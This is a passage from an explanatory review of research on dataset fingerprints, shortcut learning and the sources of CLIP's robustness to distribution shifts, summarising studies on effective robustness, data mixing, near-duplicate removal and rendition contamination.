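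Saleknia and Sabokrou's own results show the same effect. A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 representations named the right corpus 66.91 percent of the time, so the representations contain much more information about the source than clustering found. That information need not be about content. When Saleknia and Sabokrou used software to increase the resolution of DataComp images, a linear classifier distinguished the new versions from the originals 76.61 percent of the time, although both showed the same things. Clustering scored 50.01 percent, about what guessing would give. They count this in favour of clustering, since it was unaffected by a difference unrelated to content. But the result also shows that clustering can miss a difference that is present in the representations, so it could miss a difference in content too.

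They also tried every number of clusters from two to ten, and the clusters still matched the corpora only weakly. This does not remove the problem, since finer clusters can still follow the main divisions between subjects.

Both kinds of signal therefore seem to be real. Resolution probably accounts for much of the 84.7 percent, and it explains why such a small network did so well. But it seems unlikely to account for most of the 63.8 percent that Zeng and colleagues obtained from captions. The total can't be divided between the two, because a classifier that loses one cue can use the other instead.

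### When an invisible trace predicts content

Resolution and other traces of cameras and software would be harmless if they were unrelated to what a model is trained to learn. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 networks that turn images into representations. A linear classifier could identify the level of compression, sharpening or resizing from the representations of the best CLIP-style models more than 80 percent of the time. Chance was 17 percent for compression and 33 percent for the other two. Networks trained without labels or captions generally retained less of this information.

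In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) offer the explanation that the traces help a model predict the caption, because certain subjects tend to go with certain cameras and settings. They examined about 40 million images in a LAION release whose camera settings were still recorded. Pictures with captions about football, for example, were usually taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand further from the action.

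They then drew three sets of 6.4 million images from that corpus. One kept the natural association between camera settings and subjects, another strengthened it, and the third weakened it. CLIP-style models trained on the strengthened set were the most easily misled by the type of camera when matching pictures of the same thing. They were also the worst at recognising objects in general, and the models trained on the weakened set were the best. These models were small by current standards, but the experiment shows that a camera trace can become a shortcut when a model learns from web captions.

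Stojnić and colleagues added a layer to existing models and trained it to hide the traces left by differences in compression. This improved many models' accuracy on unfamiliar material, including corrupted images, artistic renditions and sketches. The models that had been most sensitive to the traces gained the most. The layer sometimes lowered accuracy for DINOv2, which was less sensitive to begin with.

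### Filtered text

Text corpora provide a cleaner comparison because many of them start from the same archive. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three widely used corpora of English web text, all consist of text extracted from Common Crawl pages, with duplicates removed and poor pages discarded using similar rules. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to identify which of the three a passage came from. It was right 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. When choosing only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 88 percent of the time, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63 percent.

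Formatting explains part of this. After Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features, accuracy at telling C4 from FineWeb fell from 87.4 to 72.4 percent. A classifier that used only word counts scored 63.5 percent, so the vocabulary differs as well. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every passage. Accuracy was still 79.5 percent when they asked the model only to preserve length and content, and 66.0 percent when they also told it to avoid unnecessary formatting. Small choices in processing the same archive evidently affected layout, wording and subject matter.

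Models trained on different web datasets also reproduce some of the differences between them in their output. Mansour and Heckel took three language models, each trained on a different filtered corpus, and had them generate text from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.2 percent of the generated passages to the right corpus, compared with 89.8 percent of original passages. The starting tokens came from the openings of texts in each model's own corpus, which may have helped the classifier slightly. Zeng and colleagues found a similar result for images when they trained a separate generator on each of the three web corpora. A classifier identified the right generator for 77.6 percent of the generated images.

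Models trained on one corpus also predict text from the others less well. Mansour and Heckel trained small language models on each of seven filtered corpora and on an equal mixture of all seven, using the same total amount of text each time. They measured *perplexity*, where a lower score means the model predicts a text better. On text from DCLM, one of the seven, the model trained only on DCLM scored 32.3, and the models trained on other single corpora scored 45 or higher. The mixture model scored 33.4, although only a seventh of its training text came from DCLM. It also had the lowest perplexity on two collections of text from outside the seven corpora.

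Mixing sources made the model better at predicting text from elsewhere, which supports the weak form of the convergence claim. The mixture model also came close to the specialist model on both DCLM and C4, so it had not averaged the corpora into one style. DCLM's text extractor, for instance, inserts frequent line breaks, and a model that predicted them everywhere would do badly on C4. The mixture model had probably learned the patterns of each corpus and the cues for when to use them.

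### Shortcuts tied to a source

Learning when each pattern applies helps a model predict text. But if the pattern is a shortcut, it can survive in a mixed corpus even though mixing dilutes it on average. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) tried to control this problem by giving their model one set of weights for each dataset's bias and another set, shared by all the datasets, for the visual world. Ordinary networks don't separate their weights this way, so rules specific to one source can become entangled with general ones. When a new input resembles a particular source, the network may apply that source's rules.

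Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three robot policies, which are models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The policies were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a widely used pool of more than a million recorded episodes from separately collected datasets. Most of those datasets show a few tasks in a few settings, and they overlap very little. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets, all three policies instead went to pick up a can of Coke, a task that occurs only in another. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the policies relying on what the scene looked like and ignoring the instruction.

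They explain with a simple model how pooling can create such a shortcut. Let *u* stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction, and *v* for what does not, such as the camera's viewpoint. Take two datasets of equal size in which *u* and *v* are unrelated, and suppose that the datasets have no instructions or viewpoints in common. In the pool, the viewpoint reveals which dataset an episode came from, and this narrows down the instruction. The two share exactly one bit of information, the answer to "which dataset?". Dividing this by the average of the entropies of *u* and *v*, which measure how varied they are in the pool, gives

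normalised mutual information = 4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the sum of the entropies of *u* and *v* within the two datasets, four numbers in all. If each dataset has one instruction and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the instruction completely. With four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints in each dataset, each entropy is 2 bits, *C* is 8 and the result is one third. The shared bit is still there, but there is now more about the instruction that the viewpoint cannot reveal.

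Xing and colleagues tested the extreme case on a real robot arm. They further trained π0, a policy already trained extensively on robot data, on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they then asked for each task from the other task's viewpoint, the policy succeeded only 20 percent of the time. Human raters scored how far it followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction, and gave it 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

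Next they added recordings of a third task, filmed from both viewpoints. The first two tasks still appeared only from their original viewpoints, but success on the swapped combinations rose to 75 percent and the shortcut score fell to 0. Generating artificial images of each original task from the other viewpoint also helped, but less, giving 55 percent success and a shortcut score of 0.15. In these experiments, linking the sources helped more than variety alone. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations dropped to zero.

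The experiments are small, and the parts of a web corpus overlap far more than these robot datasets do. Xing and colleagues found that images from common vision datasets were much more intermingled. A model trained on web data therefore has fewer cues that identify a source with certainty. But even when sources overlap, the association remains unless either *u* or *v* occurs in the same proportions in each source. Suppose that 90 percent of the pictures in one corpus show dogs and the rest cats, and that 90 percent were taken on grass and the rest on carpet, with animal and surface unrelated. In a second corpus of the same size, 10 percent show dogs and 10 percent were taken on grass, and animal and surface are again unrelated. In the combined corpus, 82 percent of the pictures taken on grass show dogs, compared with 18 percent of those taken on carpet.

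## Why CLIP is more robust than models trained on ImageNet

Web corpora still differ in recognisable ways, but models trained on them usually perform better on unfamiliar kinds of images than models trained on ImageNet do. CLIP was the first large image-text model to show this clearly. To find out why, researchers needed to measure robustness separately from general accuracy.

### Effective robustness

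The usual robustness tests use new pictures of things in ImageNet's categories. ImageNetV2 was built by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's test set. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed objects from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. Models do worse on these sets than on ImageNet, but models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on these sets too.

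This makes raw scores hard to interpret. Suppose one model gets 80 percent on ImageNet and 75 percent on a new test set, while another gets 90 and 76 percent. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), who give this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed comparing each model with what its ImageNet score would lead one to expect. If acc₁(*f*) is the accuracy of model *f* on ImageNet and acc₂(*f*) its accuracy on the new test set, its *effective robustness* is

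ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

The function β is the trend among ordinary models trained on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 of them. The trend is a straight line once both accuracies are converted to log odds:

logit(β(*x*)) = *w* logit(*x*) + *b*, where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

The fit supplies *w* and *b*. On ImageNetV2 the line predicts the accuracy of ordinary models almost perfectly.

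Models trained on ImageNet that score 75 percent on ImageNet lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so β(0.75) is about 63 percent. CLIP models with the same ImageNet accuracy lose only about 6 points and reach 69 percent, which gives an effective robustness of 69 − 63 = 6 points. People do about equally well on the two test sets, so at this accuracy CLIP closes roughly half of the robustness gap between ImageNet-trained models and people.

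Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses makes the model less useful but can raise its effective robustness, because guesses are no less accurate on sketches than on photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a technique raises accuracy on the new test set itself.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" surveyed 204 models before CLIP. Only training on larger and more varied data improved effective robustness on several natural distribution shifts, but not consistently. For example, two models trained on the same 300 million Google images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points.

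### Isolating the cause

CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts to classify, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to match the right pairs and separate the wrong ones.

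They ruled out the number of images as the cause of CLIP's robustness without running their own experiment, citing earlier work in which researchers trained models on random fractions of a dataset. Those models were less accurate but stayed on the same trend, so their effective robustness did not change. But a random fraction has the same mix of images as the whole dataset, so this evidence covers only the effect of adding more of the same kind of data. A corpus of 400 million images could still improve robustness by including kinds of pictures that a smaller collection lacks.

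To test the effect of text, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and natural captions. Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, and an early release of the dataset listed their web addresses. They used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training photographs, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. For 94 percent of the photographs, the text includes the name of the correct category.

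Fang and colleagues then trained a CLIP-style model on the photographs and captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs and their labels. The CLIP-style model reached 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet and the classifier 48.7 percent, but on most of the shifted test sets the two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend. Neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's text network, which had already been trained on 400 million captions, made the new model more accurate but gave it no additional effective robustness.

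In their next experiment, Fang and colleagues did the reverse, keeping web images and discarding most of the language. They started with a network that other researchers had trained with SimCLR on only the images from a 15-million-item subset of YFCC. SimCLR trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. Fang and colleagues then searched the captions for ImageNet category names and kept only images whose captions matched exactly one. They trained the network as an ordinary classifier on the resulting 1.7 million labelled images.

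The classifier reached 35.7 percent on ImageNet, compared with 37.9 percent for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Averaged over the shifted test sets, the classifier scored 18.8 percent and the CLIP model 19.9 percent, and their effective robustness was similar. The experiment used no language model and almost nothing from the captions except the words that supplied the labels. Flickr users had written those words, so the experiment did not remove language entirely.

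Prompts mattered little. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of category names and caption templates, some made of random words. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. The contrastive loss did not seem to explain CLIP's robustness either, because models trained on ImageNet pictures alone with different contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

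The remaining explanation is the kind of images CLIP was trained on. If this is right, language contributes to robustness indirectly, because captions let developers train on a wide range of pictures that nobody has labelled.

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports the same contrast. CLIP models trained on web datasets were robust, while those trained on ImageNet-Captions had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. The ImageNet-Captions models came from Fang and colleagues, so this result confirms the measurements but does not repeat the training.

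### Mixing dilutes robustness

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining several web sources makes CLIP more robust. They trained CLIP models on six sources: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, Wikipedia, Shutterstock (stock photos) and RedCaps (Reddit posts).

No data source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and models trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, which differs least from ImageNet, all six sources produced the same trend.

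Nguyen and colleagues then combined 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the trend for models trained on this mixture lay between the trends for models trained on either source alone. It also lay between them with all 30 million pairs. As the researchers changed the proportions, the trend moved smoothly from one source's trend to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave the same trend as training one model on an equal mixture.

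They explain this with a simple mathematical model. Each picture is a list of numbers with one of two labels, and the difference between the average pictures for the two labels points in some direction. Call this direction *a* in the training data, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ in two equally difficult tests. For a linear classifier trained on *n* examples, accuracy on test *i* is approximately

accᵢ = Φ(*c*√*n* (*u*ᵢ · *a*))

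Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *c* depends on the noise, the training method and the length of the list. Dividing the two accuracies, after undoing Φ, gives the slope of the trend:

Φ⁻¹(acc₂)/Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = (*u*₂ · *a*)/(*u*₁ · *a*)

The number of examples cancels out of the slope, so more data from the same source moves a model along its trend without changing the slope, as in the experiments with random fractions of the data. If a second source has direction *b*, mixing the two equally replaces *a* with (*a* + *b*)/2, and the new slope lies between the slopes of the two sources.

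Suppose that *u*₁ · *a* is 1 for both sources, while *u*₂ · *a* is 0.8 for source A and 0.4 for source B. With enough data from A to make *c*√*n* equal to 1, the classifier gets 84.1 percent on the first test and 78.8 percent on the second. Adding the same amount of equally noisy data from B doubles *n* and lowers the slope from 0.8 to 0.6, which raises the scores to 92.1 and 80.2 percent. A classifier trained only on A that reached 92.1 percent on the first test would have reached 87.1 percent on the second, so the data from B lowered effective robustness by about 7 points even though it raised accuracy on both tests.

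Mixing sources therefore weakens each source's artifacts, as the weak form of the convergence claim predicts, but it also weakens whatever made the best source robust. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that sampling randomly from every available source does not produce a better dataset, and they recommend taking more data from the better ones.

The same mathematical model suggests why filtering data with an existing model, as LAION's makers did with CLIP, can improve robustness. If the filtering model is more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered data, training on the filtered data produces a robustness trend between those of the two models. Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody had yet checked whether CLIP and Common Crawl meet this condition.

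Most of the training sets Nguyen and colleagues used had at most 15 million image-text pairs, far fewer than commercial models use. They argue that their results should carry over to larger sets because CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's, which were trained on 400 million. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) warn in *Caption supervision enables robust learners* that trends among weak models may not continue among strong ones when the loss changes. Nguyen and colleagues kept the loss the same, so the warning applies more to comparisons between CLIP and ordinary classifiers.

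### Do captions help directly?

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues that Fang and colleagues were wrong to dismiss the captions and the loss. If almost every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, an ordinary classifier can more easily learn to predict "cow" from the grass, because grass varies less between pictures than cows do. A CLIP-style model also has to match each cow picture with its own caption rather than another cow's. If the captions describe the animals, the differences between cows help it do this.

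In their mathematical version, *y* is the label (1 or −1), *z*_cow is a feature of the animal with variance σ² within each label, and *z*_grass is a feature of the background that points to the right label with probability *p*. After training, the similarity between a picture and the caption for label *y* is approximately

(1 + σ²) *y* *z*_cow + (2*p* − 1) *y* *z*_grass

If σ is 1 and *p* is close to 1, the model gives the cow twice as much weight as the grass. It is then right about 69 percent of the time when the background is misleading, whereas an ordinary classifier is right at most a third of the time. If the captions name the animal but never describe it, the σ² term disappears, the weights become equal and the model's accuracy on these images falls to 50 percent.

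Xue and colleagues also trained small networks on real captioned images and found that the networks were less robust when bare category labels replaced the captions. But the small networks were built on top of larger ones that other researchers had already trained, so the comparison does not show how much robustness captions provide when a model learns from scratch.

The theory need not conflict with the ImageNet-Captions result. On Flickr, one photograph of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER", and one of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The argument requires captions that describe what the object looks like, and these barely do. Fang and colleagues also found that a model trained on ImageNet with captions that merely inserted the label into a template behaved like an ordinary classifier, which fits the theory well.

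Feuer and colleagues found that the loss's effect on robustness depends on the training dataset. They turned captions into labels by searching for category names, then compared ordinary classifiers trained on these labels with CLIP-style models. The classifiers were sometimes more robust when trained on LAION and Conceptual Captions, but always less robust when trained on YFCC.

They also tested the effect of the rest of the caption by blanking out every word that was not part of a category name or prompt. Accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet fell from 57.4 to 47.6 percent, and average accuracy on the shifted sets fell from 21.7 to 17.7 percent. The ratio between the two scores barely changed, from 0.378 to 0.372, so the additional words had made the model more accurate but had done little to improve its robustness relative to its accuracy.

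*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that more descriptive captions increase robustness to imbalance in web data, where some categories are far more common than others. With such captions, a model's accuracy on a category follows the category's frequency less closely. Language therefore helps with this kind of robustness, but that does not explain why CLIP copes with sketches.

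Two studies from 2025 support the view that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training images, though the captions may also contribute. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) varied the range of visual styles in the training data while keeping the datasets comparable in size. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5 percent of test sketches. Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles to the training data, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1 percent.

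Ordinary classifiers also became more robust as the range of styles grew, but CLIP models were still more robust. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be the reason. The added pictures had only template captions, such as "an image of a dog", so any benefit from richer captions would have to come from the captions of the original photographs.

In the other study, *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same 10 million DataComp images, once with captions (CLIP) and once without (DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2). They then trained a simple classifier on top of each network using ImageNet's labels. The CLIP version scored 65.8 percent on ImageNet and 53.0 percent on ImageNetV2, while the DINO version scored 66.4 and 53.5 percent. Captions did help with fine distinctions, raising accuracy at identifying car models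 from 54.1 to 74.7 percent.

These equal scores give Fang and colleagues only limited support, because Nguyen and colleagues could not tell their six sources apart on ImageNetV2. Training a classifier with ImageNet's labels may also remove the robustness advantage, since CLIP is most robust when it receives no labelled examples. However, none of these studies matched CLIP's advantage by adding captions to ImageNet's pictures.

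### The choice of reference

All of these measurements compare models that have equal accuracy on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this favours CLIP. A model trained on ImageNet has an advantage on ImageNet's test set, so β predicts a higher score on other test sets than the model achieves. A model trained on other pictures lacks this advantage, so it is more likely to exceed its prediction.

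Shi and colleagues showed this by changing the reference test set from ImageNet to YFCC. They held out part of YFCC, labelled it by matching captions with category names, and plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on the held-out images. Models trained on ImageNet now appeared more robust than CLIP models trained on YFCC, the opposite of the result for the same models with ImageNet as the reference.

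Their solution is to predict accuracy under distribution shift from both references together:

logit(β(*x*, *y*)) = *w*₁ logit(*x*) + *w*₂ logit(*y*) + *b*

Here *x* is accuracy on ImageNet and *y* is accuracy on a test set drawn from the other training corpus. They fitted this trend to models trained on ImageNet, on the other corpus, and on mixtures of the two. To make the comparison fair, they also fitted the single-reference trend to the same models, so the ImageNet models' effective robustness no longer averages zero. The table gives average effective robustness over four shifted test sets.

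| Models | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet (compared with YFCC) | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on ImageNet (compared with LAION) | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The LAION models are 11 points ahead of the ImageNet models when ImageNet is the only reference, but the difference disappears when both references are used. Using both also makes the predictions much more accurate. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explains 22 percent of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, while the two accuracies together explain 98 percent.

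The effect does not require captions. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled pictures. The ImageNet classifiers were on average 2.58 points above the common trend when CIFAR-10 alone was the reference, but only 0.04 points above it when both datasets were used as references.

The objection changes what the advantage means but doesn't remove it in practice. Of two models with equal ImageNet scores, the one trained on LAION will still do better on sketches. Crabbé and colleagues keep ImageNet as the reference because the models clearly differ there. Nguyen and colleagues defend the original measure because it compares two tests that people find equally easy. A perfectly robust model would do equally well on both, whatever its training data.

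Controlling for accuracy on LAION also has a problem. That accuracy partly reflects how familiar a model is with web pictures, which may be what makes it better at sketches. If so, controlling for it would remove the advantage that needs explaining. Shi and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, but they count against the idea that CLIP generalises further from its own training data than an ordinary classifier does from ImageNet.

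Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't be used on models with private training data, including OpenAI's CLIP. It also assumes that the shifted test sets differ from every model's training data, though a web corpus may contain many sketches and paintings. And all these test sets came from work on ImageNet models, so they provide little evidence of how CLIP does on tests built around its own shortcuts.

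### Diversity, coverage and quality

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training distribution, Nguyen and colleagues write about quality, and Crabbé and colleagues write about both. Diversity is the range of variation in the training images, while quality is how clean and informative the individual examples are, for instance whether a caption matches its image. Both differ from coverage, which is whether the training images include the kind of picture in the test. Replacing ImageNet with YFCC changes all three at once, along with the proportions of different subjects.

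An experiment by Feuer and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the captions from the effect of the images. They trained one CLIP-style model on 2 million random image-caption pairs from YFCC, and another on 2.2 million pairs whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet category. The first model averaged 5.4 percent accuracy on the shifted test sets, and the second averaged 10.8 percent. The gap on ImageNet itself was smaller, with accuracies of 11.9 and 16.7 percent. The selected captions may have described their images better, but the selected images were also more likely to show the categories in the test.

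Mixing YFCC with LAION did not beat the better of the two, which suggests that drawing on more sources is not enough to make a model robust. Careful editing does not seem to be enough either, because Wikipedia's images did not produce the most robust models. Different sources were best on different tests, which fits better with the explanation that robustness depends on the kinds of picture the data covers. Later researchers examined that explanation by removing particular kinds of picture from web data and retraining.

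Kempf and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of diversity, since the model improved on sketches without training on the sketch collection. But clip art and paintings are more like sketches than photographs are, and some of the added styles slightly lowered accuracy on the test style. Even after training on all the other styles, the model could not recognise Quickdraw doodles, which are much cruder than the other drawings.

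## How much of CLIP's robustness comes from having seen the test domain

CLIP may recognise sketches because it learned patterns from varied web data that hold for almost any picture of an object, such as the outline of a dog. Or the web may contain many sketches, in which case ImageNet-Sketch was an unfamiliar test for ImageNet models but not for CLIP. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's training images explain its effective robustness, which is consistent with either explanation.

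OpenAI's researchers raised the second possibility in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP. They wrote that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation, and that the hope was instead that a large and varied training set would make all data "effectively in-distribution". They found a gap in that coverage when they tested CLIP on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it classified only 88 percent correctly. A very simple classifier that used raw pixels did better, though it had been trained on labelled digits.

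### Removing near copies

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first measured how closely CLIP's training images resemble the test images. They compared the images using a CLIP model's representations, which give identical images a similarity of 1. LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs, contained near duplicates of 3.1 percent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04 percent. More of ImageNet's own test photographs had near duplicates in ImageNet's training set (2.67 percent) than in LAION-400M (0.14 percent).

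CLIP also did better on sketches that resembled its training images. Its accuracy rose from 35 percent on sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38 to 69 percent on sketches with a duplicate in the training data. The duplicates can't have raised the overall score much, because only 3.1 percent of the sketches had one, and 34 extra points on those would add about one point overall. The wider correlation between similarity and accuracy is harder to interpret, since common subjects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have similar images online. To test whether the similar images caused the higher accuracy, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them from the training data and retrained the model.

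Their rule used ImageNet as the yardstick. For each test image *t*, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and recorded its similarity, *s*(*t*). They then went through LAION and applied the following test to every picture *x*:

delete *x* if similarity(*t*, *x*) > *s*(*t*) for at least one test image *t*

Suppose the ImageNet training picture closest to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The rule deletes a LAION picture with a similarity of 0.7 to the sketch and keeps one with a similarity of 0.5, unless that picture is too close to another test image. The researchers also added ImageNet's training pictures to LAION, so after pruning, the nearest training image was exactly as close to each test image as it is for a model trained on ImageNet.

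To save computing time, they started with about 200 million LAION images, having already removed redundant ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
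| Pruned against six test sets at once | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

A model trained on ImageNet that scores about 68 percent on ImageNet can be expected to score roughly 14 percent on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP scored about 36 points above that level when trained on its full training set, and still scored about 31 points above it after Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images highly similar to the test images. They concluded that those images contribute to CLIP's performance but explain only a small part of it.

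Their rule deletes, for example, sketches of violins that closely resemble the ones in the test, but it leaves many other sketches. The style therefore remains in the training data, and CLIP could still learn from it how line drawings relate to photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and said that removing every sketch would require a nearly perfect style classifier and decisions about borderline cases such as tattoos.

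### Removing the whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They wanted to measure *domain contamination*, which occurs when training data contains the style or kind of material that a test treats as unseen. A corpus without duplicates can still have this problem.

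One of the researchers hand-labelled 19,000 random LAION images, mainly by texture. An image counted as natural if it preserved the fine texture of real things, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Mixtures and edge cases counted as ambiguous. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set the confidence thresholds high enough that 98 percent of the accepted images in a validation set had the right label. Such strict thresholds excluded most of the corpus, leaving 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition) out of about 200 million.

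At least 7.9 percent of the images in the corpus were therefore renditions, compared with at least 0.4 percent in ImageNet. The researchers also ran the classifiers on the most heavily pruned dataset from the 2023 study and found that it still contained at least 11 million renditions.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested them on several collections of photographs and of renditions. Some of these collections also contained images of the other kind, so the researchers used the classifiers to remove them. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned collections, in percent.

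| Training images | Natural tests | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random LAION images | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The random LAION images also included many ambiguous ones, which could have contributed to the difference. The mixed training sets avoid this problem because they differ from the first set only in replacing some natural images with renditions.

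Training on more natural images did not close the gap. On most of the rendition tests, the model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on the same number of random LAION images, at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images. Its effective robustness on renditions was also much closer to that of ImageNet models.

The classifiers make some mistakes, so a few renditions probably remained in LAION-Natural, and a model that had never seen any might score below 17.81 percent. The researchers also did not control which objects appeared in each training set, which could have affected the size of the drop. But a shortage of the tested objects in LAION-Natural should also have lowered accuracy on natural images, and that accuracy did not fall.

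Renditions don't explain CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because ImageNet models get them wrong), the model trained on LAION-Natural, which excludes renditions, was as robust as models trained on all of LAION. LAION's photographs may include more odd viewpoints and cluttered rooms than ImageNet's, which could explain the advantage, but this experiment did not remove those photographs.

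Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the ratio of renditions to natural images while keeping the total fixed. The best ratios overall were 1:3 to 1:1 according to the paper's text but 1:1 to 3:1 according to a caption, so only 1:1 is in both ranges. In another experiment, they added renditions to training sets with a fixed number of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The models had evidently learned something useful about renditions from natural images, but adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of natural images.

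### Sketches of other things

Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP did so well in the 2023 study because it made up for the pruned images by combining the remaining sketches with photographs of the missing objects, though they have not tested this on LAION. In their own experiments, adding other styles to the training photographs raised a model's accuracy on sketches from 19.5 to 30.1 percent. Accuracy rose to 36.9 percent when they also added sketches of objects that did not appear in the test. A model trained on sketches of the tested objects reached 44.3 percent, so other styles and sketches of other objects supplied about 17 of the 25 points between the first model and the last.

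Training on a style for only some categories can also lower accuracy. In one version of the experiment, the added sketches showed some of the categories the model could choose from in the test, but none of the correct answers. Accuracy was 28.1 percent, lower than with no sketches at all. Kempf and colleagues think the model had learned a shortcut, which was to treat every sketch as one of the categories that had appeared as sketches in training. The same effect occurred with Quickdraw doodles, where a model trained on doodles of some categories recognised 50.7 percent of new doodles from those categories but only 1.7 percent of doodles from the others.

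### Common and rare concepts

A corpus can also cover some subjects much better than others. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, most of them objects, occurred in five image-text datasets. An image-text pair counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. If *f* is the number of pairs that contain a concept, a model's average accuracy on concepts of that frequency is approximately

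accuracy = *α* + *β* log₁₀ *f*

where *α* and *β* depend on the model and the task. Each tenfold increase in frequency goes with the same gain of *β* points. If *β* were 10, for example, a concept with 100 pictures would need 1,000 to gain 10 points and 10,000 to gain 20.

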